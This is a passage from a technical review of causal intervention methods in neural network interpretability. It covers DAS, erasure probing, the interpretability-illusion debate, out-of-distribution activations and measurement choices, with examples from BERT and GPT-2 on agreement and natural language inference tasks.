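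The researchers also ran the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. If b₁, …, bₖ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, the classifier receives

h′ = (h · b₁)b₁ + … + (h · bₖ)bₖ.

Accuracy rose steeply after the first few directions for the label and for the two features combined, and almost as steeply for the word relation. For monotonicity, it rose little faster than with random directions, so this test doesn't establish that the models use monotonicity.

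The keep-only test needs comparisons with many random sets of directions, because results vary widely between sets. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes matched the original model's accuracy, while other random choices did far worse. Accuracy also has to recover eventually as more directions are kept, so only the speed of the recovery is informative.

Erasing the label is a useful check on any erasure experiment of this kind. If removing the answer itself doesn't hurt the model's performance, the method has little chance of detecting a feature the model uses to reach that answer. Incomplete erasure mostly affects null results on NLI. When Lasri and colleagues erased number, BERT's agreement accuracy fell by up to 33 points, which incomplete erasure can't explain. Their null results at particular layers and positions are more open to doubt.

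### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how copying along a direction can give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Their example is a network that takes a number x, computes three neurons (x, 0, x), and outputs

2h₂ + h₃,

which equals x. Neuron 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Neuron 2 could change the output, but it is always zero. Only neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

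Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5.

| Copied from the source | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The intervention in the last row gives the same output as copying neuron 3, but it leaves neuron 3 at 1. The source and base activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Copying that part uses the difference in neuron 1, which does not affect the output, to change neuron 2, which does.

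Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary", and they used DAS to look for a direction that stores the order of the names. They searched the 3,072 hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8. The MLP maps these to an output of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that space have no effect on the rest of the model.

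Copying the learned direction from a sentence with the names in the other order cut the logit difference in favour of "Mary" by 46.7%, while copying all 3,072 values increased the difference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction in the layer's main vector, which carries information past the MLP as well as through it. That direction passed, because the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

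### The reply, and what remains in dispute

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that neuron 3 fails the same check. Changing the neurons in the proportions (0, −1, 2) does not affect the output, and removing that component from neuron 3's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject neuron 3 even though it carries the input.

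This calculation depends on the remainder's length of about 0.45. Copying along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if we scale the remainder to that length, the output is exactly 5, so neuron 3 passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its remainder points the same way. The check therefore can't identify the misleading direction in this network with either length. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the three neurons makes the good and bad directions swap roles. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix values from separate components.

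The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% cut in the logit difference can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In this experiment, however, GPT-2 initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% cut lowers that to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even though it rarely reverses the answer.

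Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about a further experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass this test by returning the source's answer, without storing anything about facts in general. Testing on held-out examples would expose this.

The remaining disagreement is partly about interpretation. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, not as an illusion. That is reasonable when asking what a direction can make a model do, but a pathway that is inactive on ordinary sentences is not evidence that GPT-2 uses a stored number when it reads them.

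### When a part has more effect than the whole

In GPT-2's MLP, the learned direction had an effect that copying the entire activation did not have. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a general control. Copying a whole activation involves no training, so its effect shows what the model itself passes on from that location.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference. For small changes, copying along a direction d of length 1 has an effect of

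(w · d)(d · Δ),

and copying the whole activation has an effect of w · Δ. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the answer back.

Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying everything has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and copying only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The property changes only the first coordinate, so the larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction represents the property better.

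DAS usually trains with a loss that keeps falling as the model grows more confident in the source's answer, so it tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on six agreement tasks in fourteen models, using sentence pairs that differed only in the subject's number. They intervened on the final vector at the last word, where copying the whole vector has the total effect. DAS exceeded the total effect in all 84 pairs of task and model, and its median effect was 1.20 to 2.14 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained the direction to match the total effect, its effect differed from the total by a median of 3.0% across their wider set of tasks.

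In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation copying at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 combinations, DAS shifted the answer even though copying the whole activation, alone or with one other region, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

Much of the excess depends on attention. A learned direction can make a later word attend to a position that would otherwise get little of its attention. When the researchers froze attention weights at their original values, 58% of DAS's excess disappeared, while whole-activation copying kept 90% of its effect.

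For agreement, these results cast doubt on the size of DAS effects and on claims that number is represented wherever DAS succeeds. They don't undermine the basic finding that the model's internal representation of number controls the verb, because copying whole activations shows that too.

The control is harder to apply to NLI. If the source and base differ in both their nouns and their use of "not", copying a whole vector also copies the source's negation and perhaps its finished answer. A fair comparison for the word relation would use two examples that differ only in the order of the nouns, such as "pugs → dogs" and "dogs → pugs" in the same sentence.

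### Activations that no sentence produces

Combining parts of two natural activations can produce one that the model would never compute. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre.

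In real models, three methods also produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS.

This does no harm if later layers ignore the unusual part. It matters if the change switches on something that natural inputs leave off. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron computes

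max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The class A activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the class B activations are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron is zero for all four. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The neuron's value is now 0.5, and the network outputs "class A" entirely because of it. The experimenter sees the answer they predicted, but class A inputs never produce that answer through this neuron.

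Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. The penalty measures how far each altered activation is from the average of natural activations that already have the values the intervention is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the altered activations more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task, the penalty also helped the learned alignment work on classes outside its training data. Grant and colleagues stress that keeping altered activations closer to natural ones doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

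Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from natural activations identifies the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, including GPT-2 Small and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. After an intervention succeeded, the researchers could switch the pathways off to see whether the success depended on them.

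For agreement, distance to the nearest natural activation did not reliably distinguish wrong-route successes from genuine ones. It scored between 0.20 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 and Qwen, wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did, so a penalty on distance at the point of intervention may miss some of them.

A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later MLP neuron at the last word to the range it covers in natural sentences with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. On subject–verb agreement, the test scored 0.88 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, it scored 0.94 in GPT-2 but 0.63 to 0.65 in the three larger models.

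DAS often used the planted pathways when it was trained with them present. On agreement, the pathways supplied more than half of the preference in at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2, but in 38% to 76% of its successes in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the type of pathway. On a pronoun task in GPT-2, they did so in nearly all successes, and a penalty on unnatural downstream activity reduced that share to under 5%.

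In the unmodified models, the share of successful agreement interventions that relied heavily on out-of-range neurons rounded to 0.0% for whole-activation copying, average differences and ordinary DAS. The exception was a version of DAS that was barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes relied on out-of-range activity. Those 49 may have worked through a wrong mechanism, but nobody knows the true one, so this can't be confirmed. The near-zero rates don't rule out wrong mechanisms either. When planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, the same test caught 80% to 92% of wrong-route agreement successes, but it caught at most 1.5% when they didn't.

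These results are reassuring about ordinary copying in agreement experiments, but less so about the BERT experiments in which Hao and Linzen, and Ravfogel and colleagues, made the rewritten values four times as large. Repeating those experiments at natural strength, with the downstream range test, would show whether the effect depends on extreme values. The same question applies to the NLI experiments with DAS, because they combine parts of vectors from different sentence pairs, and Liu and Chen's tasks did not include NLI.

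### An alignment that does the model's work

DAS uses a rotation to match parts of an activation to variables in an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the match can take any form, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. A perfect score for such a match would therefore not be evidence of how the network works.

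In MoNLI, for example, each sentence pair also appears in reverse order, so "pugs → dogs" has a counterpart "dogs → pugs" in the same sentence. Suppose an alignment works like a lookup table that identifies each example from its word embeddings and stores which noun is more general separately from everything else. To change the word relation, the alignment looks up the counterpart and returns that example's embeddings.

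If BERT answers every example correctly, this scheme passes every test of the word relation. But the lookup table has compared the nouns, not BERT, since the embeddings at that stage represent only the words themselves.

Most studies restrict the alignment to linear maps because a rotation can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. This restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store properties along directions in activation space. If a model stores a property in some other form, a linear search may miss it. Researchers could allow more flexible maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a better score justifies.

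Linear maps can still be too flexible when they have many dimensions and are fitted to few examples. Testing the alignment on new words and sentence structures helps to detect this. So does repeating the search where the variable can't yet exist, such as in an untrained model or before information about the nouns has reached the same position. If the search succeeds there too, the result comes from fitting the alignment rather than from a variable in the model.

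The BERT results on MoNLI are more likely to mislead than the agreement results. Their perfect scores used 256 dimensions and were measured on the training data, and Geiger and colleagues then found that what looked like a relation between words split into separate information about each noun. The directions for grammatical number in later studies are one-dimensional and often work in constructions or languages outside their training data, which a memorised lookup table could not do.

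### Compensation by other components

A model may keep its answer after an intervention because another component takes over. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work which found that normally inactive components can become active when a researcher disables the usual one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention head adds 4 to the logit difference between the verb forms, and that disabling it causes a later head to add 3. The difference then falls by only 1, so the first head looks unimportant even though it normally adds the full 4.

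To detect this, a researcher can disable the first head again while holding later components at their original values. The logit difference should then fall by the full 4. The researcher can also disable both heads together, so that neither can replace the other.

Compensation matters most in agreement experiments that switch off or erase part of a transformer, because later layers and other words can often supply the subject's grammatical number. It may make a circuit look less necessary than it is. It can also distort Liu and Chen's range test, since limiting some neurons may cause later ones to compensate.

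In NLI, later layers could compensate for a change in BERT's early or middle layers and hide its effect. This can't explain Rozanova and colleagues' null results, because they altered the last vector before the classifier, leaving no later layers to compensate.

### Counting changed answers or measuring preferences

Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often an intervention produces the predicted answer, so it misses any effect too small to change the answer. A component might halve the model's preference for "is" every time and still score zero. Makelov and colleagues make this argument for their MLP direction, since three such components together could change the answer.

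Accuracy can also hide an effect that is too large. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS and whole-activation copying both changed every answer as predicted in 317 of the cases where DAS exceeded the total effect at the final vector. Both methods therefore had 100% accuracy in these cases, although DAS moved the logit difference further than the model itself does.

A logit difference has the opposite weakness, because it can change a lot on average while few answers change, as in GPT-2, where the two figures were 46.7% and 4.2%. Reporting both measures alongside the results of whole-activation copying exposes these problems.

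Agreement studies often report ratios or logit differences, which can make a component look important even if it rarely changes the verb. The BERT studies of MoNLI count labels, so they can't show whether an exchange only just changed the answer or made BERT far more confident in it than normal. BERT's classifier also computes a score for each label, so researchers could measure both scores and labels in these studies too.
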